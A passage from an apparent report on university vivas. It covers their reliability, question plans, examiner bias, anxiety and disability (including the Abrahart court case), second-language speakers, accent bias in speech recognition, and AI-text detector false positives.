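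Reliability may be lower for a ten-minute viva. Van der Vleuten and Schuwirth give reliabilities for a medical oral based on patient cases of 0.50 after one hour of testing, 0.69 after two, 0.82 after four and 0.90 after eight. The Spearman-Brown formula can also estimate the reliability of a shorter examination. For ten minutes of the same oral, *k* is 1/6 and the estimated reliability is 0.14.

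| Number of comparable vivas | Reliability if one viva has 0.14 | Reliability if one viva has 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.73 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 12 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| 24 | 0.80 | 0.94 |

If an oral examination had a reliability of 0.14, a student who scored in the top half of the class would have about a 55% chance of doing so again if re-examined, only slightly above the 50% expected by chance. With a reliability of 0.40, the chance would be 63%.

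The figure of 0.14 probably underestimates the reliability of a viva on one essay, since the medical oral had to cover much more ground. It also comes from a single study, and van der Vleuten and Schuwirth warn against reading their comparisons too strictly. But even a reliability of 0.40 would be too low to pass or fail someone on a ten-minute viva alone. The viva could reasonably count for a small part of the grade, or give staff a reason to talk to the student again.

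The formula assumes that the vivas are equally reliable and that their errors are independent. If the same harsh examiner conducts all six, the harshness does not average out. Similarly, examiners would learn a great deal about an essay from six vivas on it, but little about the student's other work.

#### Why can't a department borrow someone else's coefficient?

Reliability also depends on how much the students differ from one another, as *The standard error of measurement is a more appropriate measure of quality* points out in an analysis of British medical examinations. Suppose an examiner's marks are typically off by five, a figure called the standard error of measurement. In a class whose marks have a standard deviation of 10, the reliability is 1 − 5²/10², or 0.75. In a class of more similar students, whose marks have a standard deviation of 6, it falls to 1 − 5²/6², or 0.31, even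 though the examiner is just as accurate.

The standard error is therefore more useful than the coefficient for making a decision about one student. If the error is five marks, an examiner should be cautious about failing someone who scored 38 when the pass mark is 40, whatever the coefficient for the class.

### Do question plans and rubrics help?

The largest reported improvements in reliability come from structured vivas, in which examiners agree on the questions or the marking procedure in advance. Tutton and colleagues put reliability at 0.7 to 0.8 with a structured rating procedure and 0.3 to 0.4 without one. According to the Spearman-Brown formula, an examination would have to be between five and six times as long to raise reliability from 0.35 to 0.75 through length alone. Madhukumar and colleagues (2022) reported 0.80 for a structured viva and 0.50 for a conventional one.

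Madhukumar's figures are Cronbach's alphas, which measure how consistently students score across the parts of one examination. An examiner who is impressed by a student's first answer may mark later answers generously, which raises alpha without making the marks more accurate. A high alpha also does not show that another examiner would give similar marks.

Van der Vleuten and Schuwirth are more sceptical about structure. In their comparison, one hour of a highly standardised clinical examination had a reliability of 0.54, hardly better than the 0.50 for the oral. Candidates in this examination rotate through set tasks with simulated patients. A much less standardised format, in which an examiner watches a doctor with a real patient and asks questions afterwards, reached 0.73. They conclude that reliability comes from sampling enough content and examiners, and that standardisation alone contributes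 little.

These findings are compatible if question plans work mainly by making examiners cover more topics. An examiner who has to reach five topics cannot spend eight of ten minutes on one weak paragraph. Structured vivas may also benefit from clearer marking, and the studies do not separate the two effects. Either way, a department can plan its topics in an afternoon, while making the viva five times as long could take hundreds of hours.

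A rubric, a written description of what each grade requires, mainly addresses disagreement about marking, and the evidence that it is enough is weak. Byman Frisén and colleagues (2021) found that Swedish teachers with official guidelines could agree on what to assess and still disagree on how to assess it. For example, two examiners may both look for "independent reasoning" but disagree about whether a student who needed one hint has shown it. Agreed examples of answers at each grade would probably help more than longer descriptions.

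### Do more examiners, recordings or training help?

A second examiner can catch some errors, but may be more useful holding a separate oral. Wass and colleagues estimated that four 20-minute orals with two examiners each would raise reliability to about 0.78, and that five with one examiner each would do about as well. The first arrangement takes 160 minutes of examiners' time per candidate, and the second takes 100. Splitting up the pairs exposes candidates to more questions and more opinions.

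Two examiners may still be needed for fairness, especially in an authorship interview, where the student may later dispute what happened. Radboud University's *Oral exam* recommends two examiners, preferably not involved with the student, and advises a lone examiner to record the exam in case the student objects to the result.

Recordings let a department check its marking without repeating the examination. Brownlie suggests having other teachers check a sample of marks, which would reveal an examiner who is consistently harsh. The second marker should not see the first mark, or the two marks will not be independent, as happens when examiners confer. Marking a recording again cannot make up for an examiner who asked too little, because the second marker hears the same few answers. Agreement among AI systems that mark the same transcript has the same limit.

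Some evidence suggests that training makes examiners more consistent. Sundqvist, Sandlund and colleagues had 11 primary school teachers assess students' spoken English before and after a training programme, producing 220 assessments, and the teachers agreed more closely afterwards. The study had no untrained comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. Judging someone's English is also a different task from judging their understanding of a circuit. Training can bring a harsh examiner's marks closer to those of other examiners, but it won't help four questions cover a subject unless examiners also learn to ask about more of it.

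### What do standard questions cost?

Staff use vivas largely because they can ask follow-up questions. *Oral examination* (2019), a review of medical orals, reports that supporters claim several advantages, including the chance to probe the depth of a candidate's knowledge, move between areas and tailor questions to the individual. It finds only a few studies to support such claims. Every rule that makes vivas more alike reduces this freedom. Skovholt says in *Bedre Skole* that if schools standardised the oral too much, they could just as well set a written examination.

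Fixing the questions in advance is especially limiting when they concern submitted work. If a student says they chose Berlin because its rent data were the most complete, the natural next question is which data they found missing elsewhere. No list written beforehand could include that question, so an examiner who kept to the list would move on and leave a plausible but possibly rehearsed answer untested. Students examined on Monday could also pass the list to those examined on Thursday.

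Complete freedom also has drawbacks, because an examiner who follows every interesting answer may never reach the student's weakest section, or may press one student much harder than another. The University of Twente's *Oral Exams* recommends 15 to 20 minutes to check understanding and warns that there is time for only a few questions, so orals test depth better than breadth. Each extra follow-up takes time away from new topics, and the medical evidence suggests that new topics usually improve reliability more.

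A department could standardise the topics and leave some of the questions open. In a 15-minute viva on an essay, every student might face five topics for three minutes each: the main claim, a source, a choice of method, an objection, and something that changed between drafts. The examiner would open each topic with an agreed question, then use the remaining time freely. Brownlie recommends agreed prompts for follow-up questions as well. Examiners could also note any hints they gave, so that a second marker could take them into account.

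Vivas that follow such a plan would still differ in difficulty. A question about an objection is harder if the essay takes an unpopular position, and one student may be asked about a newspaper article while another is asked about a 60-page econometrics paper. To find out what the follow-up questions add, a department could have examiners record one mark after the agreed questions and another after the follow-ups, then compare how well each predicts the student's mark in a second viva with a different examiner.

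## Do sex, ethnicity, anxiety or disability affect oral results?

Examiners can agree on a mark and still be unfair. If every examiner in a department gave women two marks fewer than their answers deserved, a second marker from that department would confirm the biased mark. Universities guard against this in written work by hiding students' names, but in a viva the examiner sees and hears the student. A second marker could work from an anonymous transcript, but the transcript would still include the hints and follow-up questions that the first examiner chose for that student.

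Suppose the men in a class average 65 in a viva and the women 60. The examiners may have given women less credit for equally good answers. The format may have hidden some of what the women knew, for example because more of them were nervous. Or the women may have known less. Some comparisons can rule out one or more of these explanations:

| What researchers compare | What could still explain a gap between groups |
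|---|---|
| Two groups' oral marks | Examiner bias, the format or a difference in knowledge |
| Each group's oral marks with its anonymous written marks | Examiner bias or the format |
| The same people's marks in similar orals, with examiners from different subjects | Mainly examiner bias |
| The marks that different kinds of examiner give the same group | Bias that only some of the examiners have |
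| Marks for identical answers spoken by different actors | Examiner bias, including reactions to voice and manner |

### Sex

The best evidence on sex comes from the competitive examinations that France uses to recruit teachers. In *Teaching Accreditation Exams Reveal Grading Biases Favor Women in Male-Dominated Disciplines*, Breda and Hillion (2016) analysed the results of about 100,000 candidates in 11 fields between 2006 and 2013. Candidates sat written papers, which examiners marked without seeing names. The best candidates then took orals on the same subject within three months, usually with the same examiners. Breda and Hillion ranked candidates on each set of tests and compared how women's and men's ranks changed between the written papers and the orals.

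In mathematics, physics and philosophy, women gained about ten percentile ranks on men in the orals, the equivalent of 20 places in a class of 200. In literature and foreign languages, men gained three to five on women. Neither sex gained much in history, geography or the social sciences. In general, women gained most in the fields with the fewest women.

If women were simply better at speaking, they should have gained in every subject. But a physics oral might reward different skills from a literature oral, so Breda and Hillion also looked at an oral on the ethics and responsibilities of civil servants, which was the same for every subject but marked by specialists in the candidate's own. Women did better than men overall, and their advantage was again largest in male-dominated subjects.

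Some candidates had to take written and oral tests in both physics and chemistry, and among them the women's gain was nine percentile points larger in physics, the more male-dominated subject. This counts against the explanation that women who choose physics are unusually confident speakers. The written marking was not perfectly anonymous, since people can guess a candidate's sex from handwriting about 69% of the time. That would probably make the measured bias too small, because an examiner who favoured women in the oral might also favour handwriting that looked like a woman's.

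Together these checks are strong evidence that examiners' bias varied with the subject. The size of the bias in any one subject is less certain, because it could include a real difference in how well men and women speak. The results also come from recruitment, where Breda and Hillion suggest that examiners may have wanted more balance between the sexes, or may have assumed that a woman who had got so far in physics must be very good. Examiners might not think the same way about a second-year student explaining a lab report.

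A department therefore can't assume it knows which group its examiners favour. A panel with one man and one woman may not remove any bias. In the one mathematics examination for which Breda and Hillion had data on the examiners, they found no evidence that men or women systematically favoured the opposite sex.

A department could check its vivas for bias by comparing each group's viva marks with its marks in an anonymous, supervised examination on the same material. Coursework marks would be a poor benchmark. If one group outsourced more of its coursework, its marks would fall more in the viva even if the examiners were fair.

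### Ethnicity

Most of the evidence on ethnicity comes from the British examination for general practitioners. Roberts, Sarangi and colleagues (2000) studied its oral component in *Oral examinations*, after failed candidates and their colleagues suggested that racial discrimination might explain the failures. A 1995 study had found that Asian doctors who trained abroad did less well than other groups, although British Asians' success rate was not in question. The overseas-trained doctors were more likely to fail the written paper. Among candidates who reached the oral, ethnic minority doctors who had trained overseas still did proportionately worse.

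Everyone in the oral had passed the written paper, which removes some of the difference in knowledge but not all of it, since one candidate may have passed narrowly and another with ease. Roberts and colleagues used discourse analysis to study how different ways of talking and presenting oneself can lead to poor marks. Discourse analysis is the detailed study of how people use language, including intonation and turn-taking. An examiner might, for example, mistake a knowledgeable candidate's cautious answer for a sign of ignorance, without intending to discriminate.

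The college later assessed candidates in consultations with simulated patients, where examiners could see and hear them, as in a viva. *Academic performance of ethnic minority candidates and discrimination in the MRCGP examinations* (Esmail and Roberts, 2013) analysed the results of 5,095 candidates in this assessment and in a separate knowledge test. *Study raises concerns over racial discrimination in MRCGP exam* (Kmietowicz, 2013) reports that 17% of UK-trained ethnic minority candidates failed the consultations at their first attempt, compared with 4.5% of UK-trained white candidates.

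Esmail and Roberts thought that racial discrimination might be one cause. Comparing these results with scores on a knowledge test cannot show whether it was, because two doctors with equal knowledge may differ in how well they talk to patients.

Pulse's *MRCGP examiners ‘do not favour their own’, claims study* reports an analysis of 52,000 marks from 251 examiners, which tested whether examiners favoured candidates from their own ethnic group. Candidates received slightly lower marks from examiners of a different ethnic group, but this explained only 0.06% of the variation in marks. Such favouritism is therefore very unlikely to account for the gap in failure rates. However, the comparison would not reveal a bias against minority candidates that all examiners shared, because those candidates would receive low marks from everyone.

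According to *Performance of ethnic minority versus White doctors in the MRCGP assessment 2016–2021*, a judicial review in 2014 and a later review of the evidence found no racial discrimination, but the causes of the gap between the two groups' results remain poorly understood. University vivas have had much less scrutiny than the MRCGP, so a department that has never found a gap may not have looked for one.

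### Confidence and anxiety

None of these studies measured whether a confident manner or a smart appearance raises a student's mark. In the psychiatry study that Bax summarises, the students' answers were not the main influence on their results. Their manner may have affected the marks, but so may the examiners' strictness. To test the effect of manner, researchers could film actors giving the same answers, sometimes briskly and sometimes with pauses and lowered eyes, and ask different examiners to mark the recordings.

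Whether these factors affect results matters particularly when orals are used to check authorship. Brownlie warns that using orals as an "AI lie detector" can turn them into a test of confidence, since a student who wrote every word may freeze under pressure. She cites a German study in which university students felt more anxious in oral examinations than in written ones.

Higher anxiety does not necessarily mean lower marks. In *Stress experience and performance during an oral exam*, Ringeisen, Lichtenfeld and colleagues measured the anxiety of 92 students a week before a real oral examination and three times on the day. Students who found the examination more threatening were more anxious beforehand, but their anxiety also fell more steeply on the day, and a steeper fall went with better performance. However, students may relax when they can tell the examination is going well, so the good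 performance may have caused the fall.

Another German study, with over 100 participants, found that people who saw an oral examination as a challenge were less stressed and did better than those who saw it as a threat (Ruhr-University Bochum, 2023). We can't tell from this how many marks students lose to anxiety either, because well-prepared students would probably be calmer and do better anyway. The researchers advise examiners to explain the conditions in advance and create a friendly atmosphere, which takes very little effort.

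### Students who do better aloud

Some students do better in orals than in writing. Huxham, Campbell and Westwood (2010), in *Oral versus written assessments*, randomly assigned first-year biology students at Edinburgh Napier University to answer the same seven questions aloud or on paper. The 45 students in the oral group averaged 8.17 out of 14, and the 46 in the written group averaged 6.24, even though the written group had 30 minutes and the oral group at most 15.

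The oral group tended to report more nervousness, but the difference was not quite statistically significant. Women scored 2.03 marks higher in the oral than in the written test, and men scored 1.50 higher. The difference for men was not significant, but the experiment included only 28 men. The results therefore give no reason to think that orals disadvantage men, but the experiment was too small to rule out a moderate disadvantage.

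In a second test, Huxham and colleagues questioned 24 third-year students about their own field reports and about skills they had developed during the fieldwork. This is close to a viva on submitted work. Each student answered some questions aloud and others in writing, and the average score was 5.4 for oral answers and 4.6 for written ones. Because the same students gave both kinds of answer, differences in ability between two groups cannot explain the gap.

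It is harder to say whether the students explained themselves better or the examiners helped them. Examiners could clarify questions in the first test and ask supplementary ones in the second, and they may have given unconscious cues. They also knew which student they were marking. Students may also have prepared more thoroughly for an oral, since the first-year students learned four weeks in advance which test they would take.

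Orals are more accessible than written assessments for some disabled students. Huxham and colleagues describe a survey of 229 students with disabilities, who liked written examinations least and ranked orals near the top. Students with dyslexia were especially likely to prefer orals. In the biology experiment, one student asked to move from the written group to the oral group because of dyslexia, while two non-native English speakers asked to move the other way. Replacing essays with vivas may therefore help one disabled student but make the course impossible for another.

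### The Abrahart case

Natasha Abrahart, a physics student at the University of Bristol, had depression and social anxiety disorder. Her first-year marks averaged a 2:1, the second-highest class of British degree. Her second year included a compulsory laboratory module with five experiments, and after each one a demonstrator questioned students about their work for up to 25 minutes, according to the High Court's *University Of Bristol v Dr Robert Abrahart* (2024). Near the end of the year, students also had to present an experiment in small groups and take questions from an audience of about 43 other students.

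Abrahart did not speak at her first interview, in October 2017. The demonstrator marked only her laboratory notebook and gave her 8 out of 20. She missed the next three scheduled interviews and scored zero for each of those experiments. She attended the last one and again scored 8 out of 20. She died by suicide, aged 20, on 30 April 2018, the day of the group presentation. Medical experts for both sides later agreed that oral assessment had been the main cause of her depressive illness.

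The lecturer in charge of the module had emailed her the day after the first interview to ask whether anxiety or something else was making it difficult. In December the senior tutor recorded what looked like panic and anxiety about the interviews. The two men discussed giving her written questions in advance, but they wanted a recommendation from a doctor or the university's disability service first. In January the lecturer wrote that he did not want to adapt the procedure "without any 'official' reason".

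Staff later suggested a scripted discussion, and told Abrahart that she did not have to speak at the presentation if her contribution was clear. They never changed the form of assessment or the marking criteria. By the day of the presentation she had earned 27.4% of the module's marks, with 25% still available, and needed 40% to pass.

Her father sued the university. In 2022 the County Court found that the university had failed to make reasonable adjustments and had discriminated against her in two other ways, and awarded £50,000 in damages. The court rejected his separate claim of negligence. Mr Justice Linden dismissed the university's appeal in February 2024.

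#### What did the courts decide?

British equality law requires universities to make reasonable adjustments to how they assess students, but not to competence standards, which are the standards they use to determine a person's level of ability. The university argued that explaining and defending laboratory work aloud was a core skill for a physicist, and therefore a competence standard.

The course documents did not support this. Only one of the degree's 31 learning outcomes concerned spoken communication, and the university had not assigned it to the laboratory module. The county court judge found nothing in the course literature requiring students to answer orally. The High Court upheld his conclusion that the interviews were a way of finding out what students knew about their experiments, so the university could have used another.

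The County Court considered several adjustments reasonable: giving Abrahart written questions in advance, removing the oral requirement, letting her answer by text or remotely, assessing her presentation without her classmates, or using a smaller venue. The university could not rely on her failure to contact the disability service, because her disability caused that failure. The judge criticised the university for referring her to people she had never met when staff knew she could not talk to strangers.

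Mr Justice Linden expected that in many cases it would be reasonable for a university to verify what a student says or ask for expert advice. But what a disabled person says and does is evidence too, and it may be enough if the condition is severe or the matter urgent. The university also argued that it had to be fair to other students. Under official guidance cited in the judgment, their interests are relevant only when an adjustment would significantly disadvantage them.

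#### What did the courts leave open?

The High Court did not rule that oral assessment is unlawful, or that it is generally unfair to students with social anxiety. The university had not separately defended orals as a way of testing students, so the courts had no reason to weigh their merits. Another university could get a different result if its documents showed that it taught and marked spoken communication.

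We also do not know whether the adjustments would have worked. A psychiatrist told the court that receiving the questions in advance would have helped, but that Abrahart would still have found it difficult to attend. The county court judge accepted that "we will never know". Linden also declined to decide whether the university had owed Abrahart a duty of care in negligence.

The university defended its interviews on grounds of academic rigour and did not argue that it needed them to check who had done the work. A university might argue that today, but it would have to explain why it could not check authorship another way for a student who cannot speak to an examiner, since whether a student wrote the work is a separate question from how well they speak.

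### When is fluency part of what is assessed?

About 1% of adults stammer, so a department that holds vivas for 200 students can expect about two of them to do so. *In the scramble to AI-proof assessment, fluency isn't competence* (Hurst, 2026) argues that many marking schemes penalise students who stammer by rewarding "confident delivery" or a "prompt and concise response". A long pause may come from a block, in which the speaker knows the word but cannot produce it. Hurst stresses that such a pause is not a sign of poor preparation or a hidden AI script.

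He would let examiners mark delivery only where a programme explicitly teaches public speaking as a professional standard, as in the performing arts. This is a sensible default, although some courses are borderline. For example, a business student who presents recommendations to a client may need to learn to speak persuasively even if no professional body requires it.

Linden's judgment suggests that a university should identify the ability it is measuring, the standard it applies, and which parts of the examination are only ways of finding out whether the student meets that standard. In a French degree, spoken fluency may be part of the standard, but the number of people in the room probably isn't. The standard for a viva on a circuit design includes the student's reasoning but usually not the speed of the reply.

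If a university wants to assess speaking, it should give it a separate mark. An examiner can then give a student who stammers full marks for explaining why a circuit needs a second sensor, whatever mark the student gets for delivery. Speaking marks should not be used to judge authorship, because fluency does not show whether a student did the work. A student may pause because of a stammer or because they are searching for words in a second language.

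### Which adjustments weaken the check on authorship?

Many adjustments can reduce anxiety without making it easier for a student to pass off somebody else's work, such as a smaller room, no audience, a choice of time and permission to stand or sit. Brownlie also recommends giving students chances to practise and telling them the marking criteria and types of question in advance. This information would also help a student who outsourced an essay, but students who wrote their own should not have to guess what a viva involves.

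Giving the exact questions in advance is riskier, because a student could memorise answers written by an AI system. The examiner could send only the opening questions and keep the follow-ups for the day. For a student who panics at any unseen question, the examiner could hand over all the questions at the start and allow 20 minutes of supervised preparation, without a phone or internet access. Either arrangement would reveal less about authorship than an ordinary viva if the follow-ups were few or easy to predict.

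Hurst points out that an extra 25% of time does nothing to resolve a silent block or ease the pressure of speaking live. But it may still protect the student's mark, because if a student is unable to speak for four minutes of a ten-minute viva, the examiner may reach only three of five planned topics. It would be better to fix the number of topics and let the viva last as long as the student needs. Extra time barely weakens the check on authorship as long as somebody supervises the student throughout.

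#### Written alternatives

A student who cannot speak to an examiner can still answer questions live by typing. Abrahart exchanged electronic messages with her classmates about the presentation only days before it. An examiner in another room could send questions, read the replies and ask follow-up questions, while an invigilator watched the student use a university computer with no access to AI. If the student typed from home, the answers would be much weaker evidence, because the examiner could not know whether another person or an AI was writing them.

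Hurst proposes that students record a video presentation in advance, then answer questions in writing or at a later time. He thinks the questions would still protect against AI. This format might help a student who stammers to show what they know, but an AI system could write both the script and the answers. If the university needs to verify authorship, it would have to supervise at least the answers.

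A short supervised written test on the student's own submission is simpler to arrange. In the second test by Huxham and colleagues, students had eight minutes to write answers to two questions, one of them about their own field report. Examiners can use such a test to ask why a student chose a statistical method, as they would in a viva, but they can't press for more detail. Those students scored lower in writing than orally, so a department that uses both formats should check that its pass mark is equally demanding in each.

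Waiving the viva removes the check on authorship unless something replaces it. Hurst objects that a waiver also deprives students of the chance to build communication skills and signals lower expectations. But for a student with severe social anxiety, it may be the only adjustment that works at short notice. The department could look at drafts and notes instead, as the Bristol demonstrator could have done more fully with Abrahart's laboratory notebook. It could also redistribute the marks so that a missed interview does not count as a zero.

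#### Who has to ask?

Students who need an adjustment do not always receive one. Abrahart could not bring herself to contact the disability service, and according to the Equality and Human Rights Commission, the university had discussed examining her by another method but took no steps to do so. Departments can avoid some of these failures by offering everyone practice sessions, thinking time and a choice between speaking and typing. Students would then not have to disclose a diagnosis, and examiners would be less likely to find a request to type suspicious.

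If vivas are random and at short notice, as Brumby and colleagues propose, a student who needs an interpreter, a quiet room or typed questions may not be able to get them by the next morning. The department should agree these arrangements at the start of term, before it draws any names. It can then give everyone the same short notice of which piece of work the questions will cover.

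## Are second-language speakers at a disadvantage?

Suppose a Japanese-speaking student writes an essay for a British university, slowly and with a dictionary, and then has to defend it aloud in English. The student may misunderstand a question and answer a different one, which looks like evasion, or may understand it but run out of time while searching for the English words. The examiner may find an accented answer less convincing than the same answer from a native speaker. If software transcribes the exam for an AI examiner, it may record words the student never said.

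A second-language student's essay will probably be more fluent than their speech, because they can look up words and revise sentences when writing. The difference can add to an examiner's suspicion, but it is weak evidence of who wrote the essay.

### Oral and written marks for the same students

Very few studies compare the oral and written results of the same second-language students. Yanchenko (2024), in *Oral exams in introductory statistics class with non-native English speakers*, examined nine students at Akita International University in Japan, which teaches entirely in English. Each had 15 minutes to answer three questions, such as what a p-value is, and heard the questions without seeing them.

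Marks in this oral midterm correlated with marks in the written final (r = 0.80). Seven students reported their scores on the TOEFL, a standard test of English, and those with higher scores tended to do worse in the oral (r = −0.65). Yanchenko concluded that the oral seemed to test statistics rather than English.

Nine students are too few to support that conclusion. With only seven TOEFL scores, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.94 to 0.20. Both examinations were in English, so weak English could have lowered a student's marks in both. The correlation between the two sets of marks would also be the same if the oral format had lowered every student's mark by two. Yanchenko had no native speakers for comparison, and the students had all taken a programme in academic English.

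Seven of the nine students said their English made it hard to share what they knew, yet eight thought the oral had assessed them fairly. Perhaps they struggled but got their points across, since the average mark was 9.9 out of 12. The four who rated their spoken English as weak or very weak averaged 9.5, and the other five averaged 10.2.

A university could learn more by checking its own records to see whether second-language students' marks drop further than their classmates' between supervised written examinations and vivas. It could check for bias by sex in the same way.

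### Understanding the question and finding the words

Yanchenko found that students often needed to hear a question slowly and more than once. One question required students to explain how two schools of statistics would respond to a friend who thought a tsunami forecast had been wrong. The phrase "what would you say to your friend?" confused several students, and the better English speakers seemed more flustered by it. Yanchenko suspects that the weaker speakers had not fully understood the question and talked about the topic in general. That may earn some marks in a statistics examination, but in an authorship interview, someone who had read about the topic but never written the essay might answer the same way.

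A live examination also makes misunderstandings easier to fix. Yanchenko's students liked being able to ask what a question meant, and Yanchenko could ask them to clarify their answers. One student said that a theorem about averages needed "a large number of the sample mean", which could have reflected a serious misunderstanding. A follow-up question made it fairly clear that the student meant a large sample.

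Follow-up questions take time, though, and 15 minutes was too short for several students, so Yanchenko had to leave out some follow-ups, especially on the last question. A slow speaker can therefore lose the chance to clarify an answer.

*Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI* quotes an international student at New York University who took an oral examination run by an AI system. The student reported sometimes knowing the material but having difficulty "articulating my thoughts under pressure in English". Several students had worried beforehand that the system would not understand their accents. The paper concludes that the barrier was cognitive rather than acoustic, but the only evidence it gives is this student's comment.

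The NYU system made the pressure worse by treating five seconds of silence as a sign of a dropped call and asking, "Are you there?" The researchers raised the limit to 15 seconds for the next class, but students still complained of interruptions, so they now plan to allow 30. They have not compared scores across groups of students, so nobody knows whether international students' marks understated their knowledge.

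Hesitation is a poor sign that a second-language student outsourced their work. Second-language learners use fillers such as "um" more than twice as often as native speakers, according to research cited in *Beyond WER* (2026). Akehurst, Arnhold and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating deception in second language speakers*, had 52 people tell the truth or lie about their identity in a mock border interview in English. Those speaking a second language reported more nervousness and mental strain than the native speakers.

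### Do listeners trust accented speakers less?

The best-known experiment on this question is in *Why don't we believe non-native speakers?* (Lev-Ari and Keysar, 2010). Twenty-eight native speakers of American English listened to trivia statements, such as "Ants don't sleep", and marked how true each one seemed on a 14-centimetre line. Statements by native speakers averaged 7.59 cm, compared with 6.95 for speakers with a mild accent and 6.84 for those with a heavy one, a difference of about 5% of the scale.

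The listeners knew that the speakers were only reading out what the experimenter had written, so Lev-Ari and Keysar did not think prejudice explained the result. They argued that people mistake the effort of understanding an accent for a sign that the statement is false. In a second experiment they warned 27 listeners about this effect. The warning removed the difference for mild accents but not for heavy ones.

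Later experiments have produced mixed results. In 2021 Boduch-Grabka and Lev-Ari found a similar effect among 220 British listeners who heard Polish accents. The effect shrank if the listeners had first heard stories in the same accent. Barlow, Beardsley and colleagues (2024), in *The effects of exposure and explicit stereotypes on veracity judgments*, repeated that study with the same recordings and 216 listeners, and found no effect of accent or of hearing the stories.

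Lorenzoni, Faccio and Navarrete (2024), in *Does Foreign-Accented Speech Affect Credibility?*, also found no effect among 60 Italian listeners, using 40 speakers instead of a handful. But when other listeners rated the speakers themselves, they scored the foreign speakers lower on eight of 11 traits, including competence and honesty. A meta-analysis that Akehurst and colleagues cite likewise found that accents make speakers seem less intelligent, educated and trustworthy.

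Accent therefore probably does little to make an isolated statement less believable, but it does affect what people think of the speaker. The second effect is more worrying in an authorship interview, because the examiner has to decide whether to believe the student.

Experiments on lie detection come closer to that situation. Akehurst and colleagues had 128 native English speakers judge clips from the border interviews. The judges tended to believe native speakers but showed no such tendency with second-language speakers. When they could hear the accent, their accuracy in judging second-language speakers was below chance. With a transcript or a silent video, they judged both groups about equally well.

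*The effect of language proficiency on second-language lie detection* reports on another set of videos, in which people lied or told the truth about whether they had cheated on a test. The 284 undergraduates who watched them judged native speakers more accurately than second-language speakers. In a study summarised by Palo Alto University, judges were instead most accurate with the least proficient speakers. But its judges, too, were less inclined to believe those speakers than fluent ones.

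None of these experiments involved grades. The judges also had little to judge except what the person said and how they said it, whereas an examiner can compare a student's answers with the essay. The British general practice examination involved real marks, and doctors who had trained overseas did worse in its oral, but that gap could have had many causes besides accent. A department therefore can't use these studies to work out how many marks students lose because of their accent, if any.

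A department could check whether the way students sound affects their marks by having one examiner mark recordings of vivas and another mark the transcripts. If only second-language speakers got lower marks on the recordings, the way they sounded would be a likely reason. The comparison works only if the transcripts are accurate.

### Can software understand accented answers?

Al-Ali, Marew and colleagues (2026), in *CARB*, recorded 138 people from 54 countries reading answers to questions, then tested eight speech-recognition models. On average, the word error rate (roughly the share of words the software gets wrong) was about twice as high for heavily accented speech as for native speech.

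Poor pronunciation does not fully explain the errors that speech-recognition software makes with accented speech. For two of the speakers, three English tutors judged whether each answer was acceptable as spoken. Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model, made mistakes in about 40% of the accented answers that the tutors accepted, and the other models did worse. Many of the answers were single words, so the software had no surrounding sentence to use as context. Error rates were 34% to 68% for single words and 7% to 24% for full sentences, which are more like what students say in a viva.

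Newer models make fewer mistakes, but they still do better with some accents than others. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) reports these word error rates on Common Voice, a public collection of recordings by volunteers:

| Model | United States | England | India | Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec2-large | 16.4% | 16.5% | 25.2% | 23.3% |
| Whisper small | 11.5% | 13.1% | 17.6% | 20.3% |
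| Granite Speech 8B | 10.6% | 9.4% | 12.9% | 16.1% |
| Qwen3-ASR 1.7B | 5.8% | 6.7% | 7.8% | 8.0% |

Many Indian and African speakers grew up speaking English, so the table compares accents, not first and second languages. Even an 8% error rate means about eight wrong words in a 100-word answer. Most might be harmless, but if the software writes "author" when a student cites the economist David Autor, an AI examiner that reads only the transcript would see a vague reference and couldn't know that the student had given a precise one.

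Giving the software more context helps, but it can also hide mistakes. When Al-Ali and colleagues gave the models audio of the question as well as the answer, the overall error rate fell, but the models more often replaced a wrong answer with the expected one. A speaker who said "spices" instead of "species" might get credit for the right word. The NYU researchers suggest that the language models in their system can use context to repair misheard words, but they did not measure how well this works, and the same process could also correct a student's real mistakes.

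NYU added a live transcript to the examination in spring 2026 at the students' request. Students can see how the system transcribed their speech and rephrase anything it got wrong, but this does not help a student who is still searching for the words.

### Detectors may choose the wrong students

Second-language speakers may also be more likely to face an authorship interview. In 2023 Liang and colleagues ran 91 TOEFL essays by Chinese students through seven AI-text detectors, which wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of them, according to Times Higher Education's *AI text detectors ‘biased against non-native English speakers’* (2023). The same detectors were almost perfect on essays by American eighth-graders.

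Some detectors treat predictable wording as a sign of AI, and people writing in a second language often use a smaller range of words. Liang's thesis, *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), describes a test of whether this explains why detectors flag their work. The detectors flagged fewer of the TOEFL essays after ChatGPT made them sound more like a native speaker's, and more of the American essays after it simplified them. Students could therefore make their writing look more human to the detectors by having AI rewrite it.

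The 61.3% figure is a poor guide to today's leading detectors. Pangram, which sells one, reports that Turnitin wrongly flags 1.4% of longer second-language texts and 1.3% of native ones, and that its own detector wrongly flags 0.02% of second-language texts. Pangram has an interest in the comparison, but independent evidence also suggests that these tools have improved. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found very low false-positive rates for Pangram and a rival, GPTZero, on application essays submitted before ChatGPT existed.

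How staff read the results and which language the student writes in also matter. In the admissions study, GPTZero's false-positive rate rose about tenfold when the researchers also counted low-confidence results and essays labelled "mixed". *Different Time, Different Language* (2026) found that non-native writers' Czech was less predictable than native writers', the reverse of the pattern in English.

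A bias in the detector and a bias in the interview multiply each other. Suppose, purely for illustration, that interviewers wrongly conclude that 10% of native-speaking genuine authors and 20% of second-language ones outsourced their work. The table follows 1,000 genuine authors from each group:

| Genuine authors and detector | Called to interview | Wrongly found to have outsourced |
|---|---|---|
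| Native speakers, Turnitin's rate | 13 | 1 |
| Second-language speakers, Turnitin's rate | 14 | 3 |
| Second-language speakers, average rate in 2023 | 613 | 123 |

With the better detector, nearly all of the remaining gap comes from the interview. The true gap could be wider, because the calculation assumes that flagged students are no more likely than others to do badly in the interview. A student with a small English vocabulary might write predictable prose and also struggle to explain it aloud.

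Yanchenko points out that students may write an assignment in Japanese and have an application translate it into English. A detector might flag the translation, and the student might not recognise some of its vocabulary in a viva, even if every idea was their own. Whether the student broke a rule depends on the course's policy on translation, so an interviewer should ask about translation before drawing conclusions from a word the student doesn't know.

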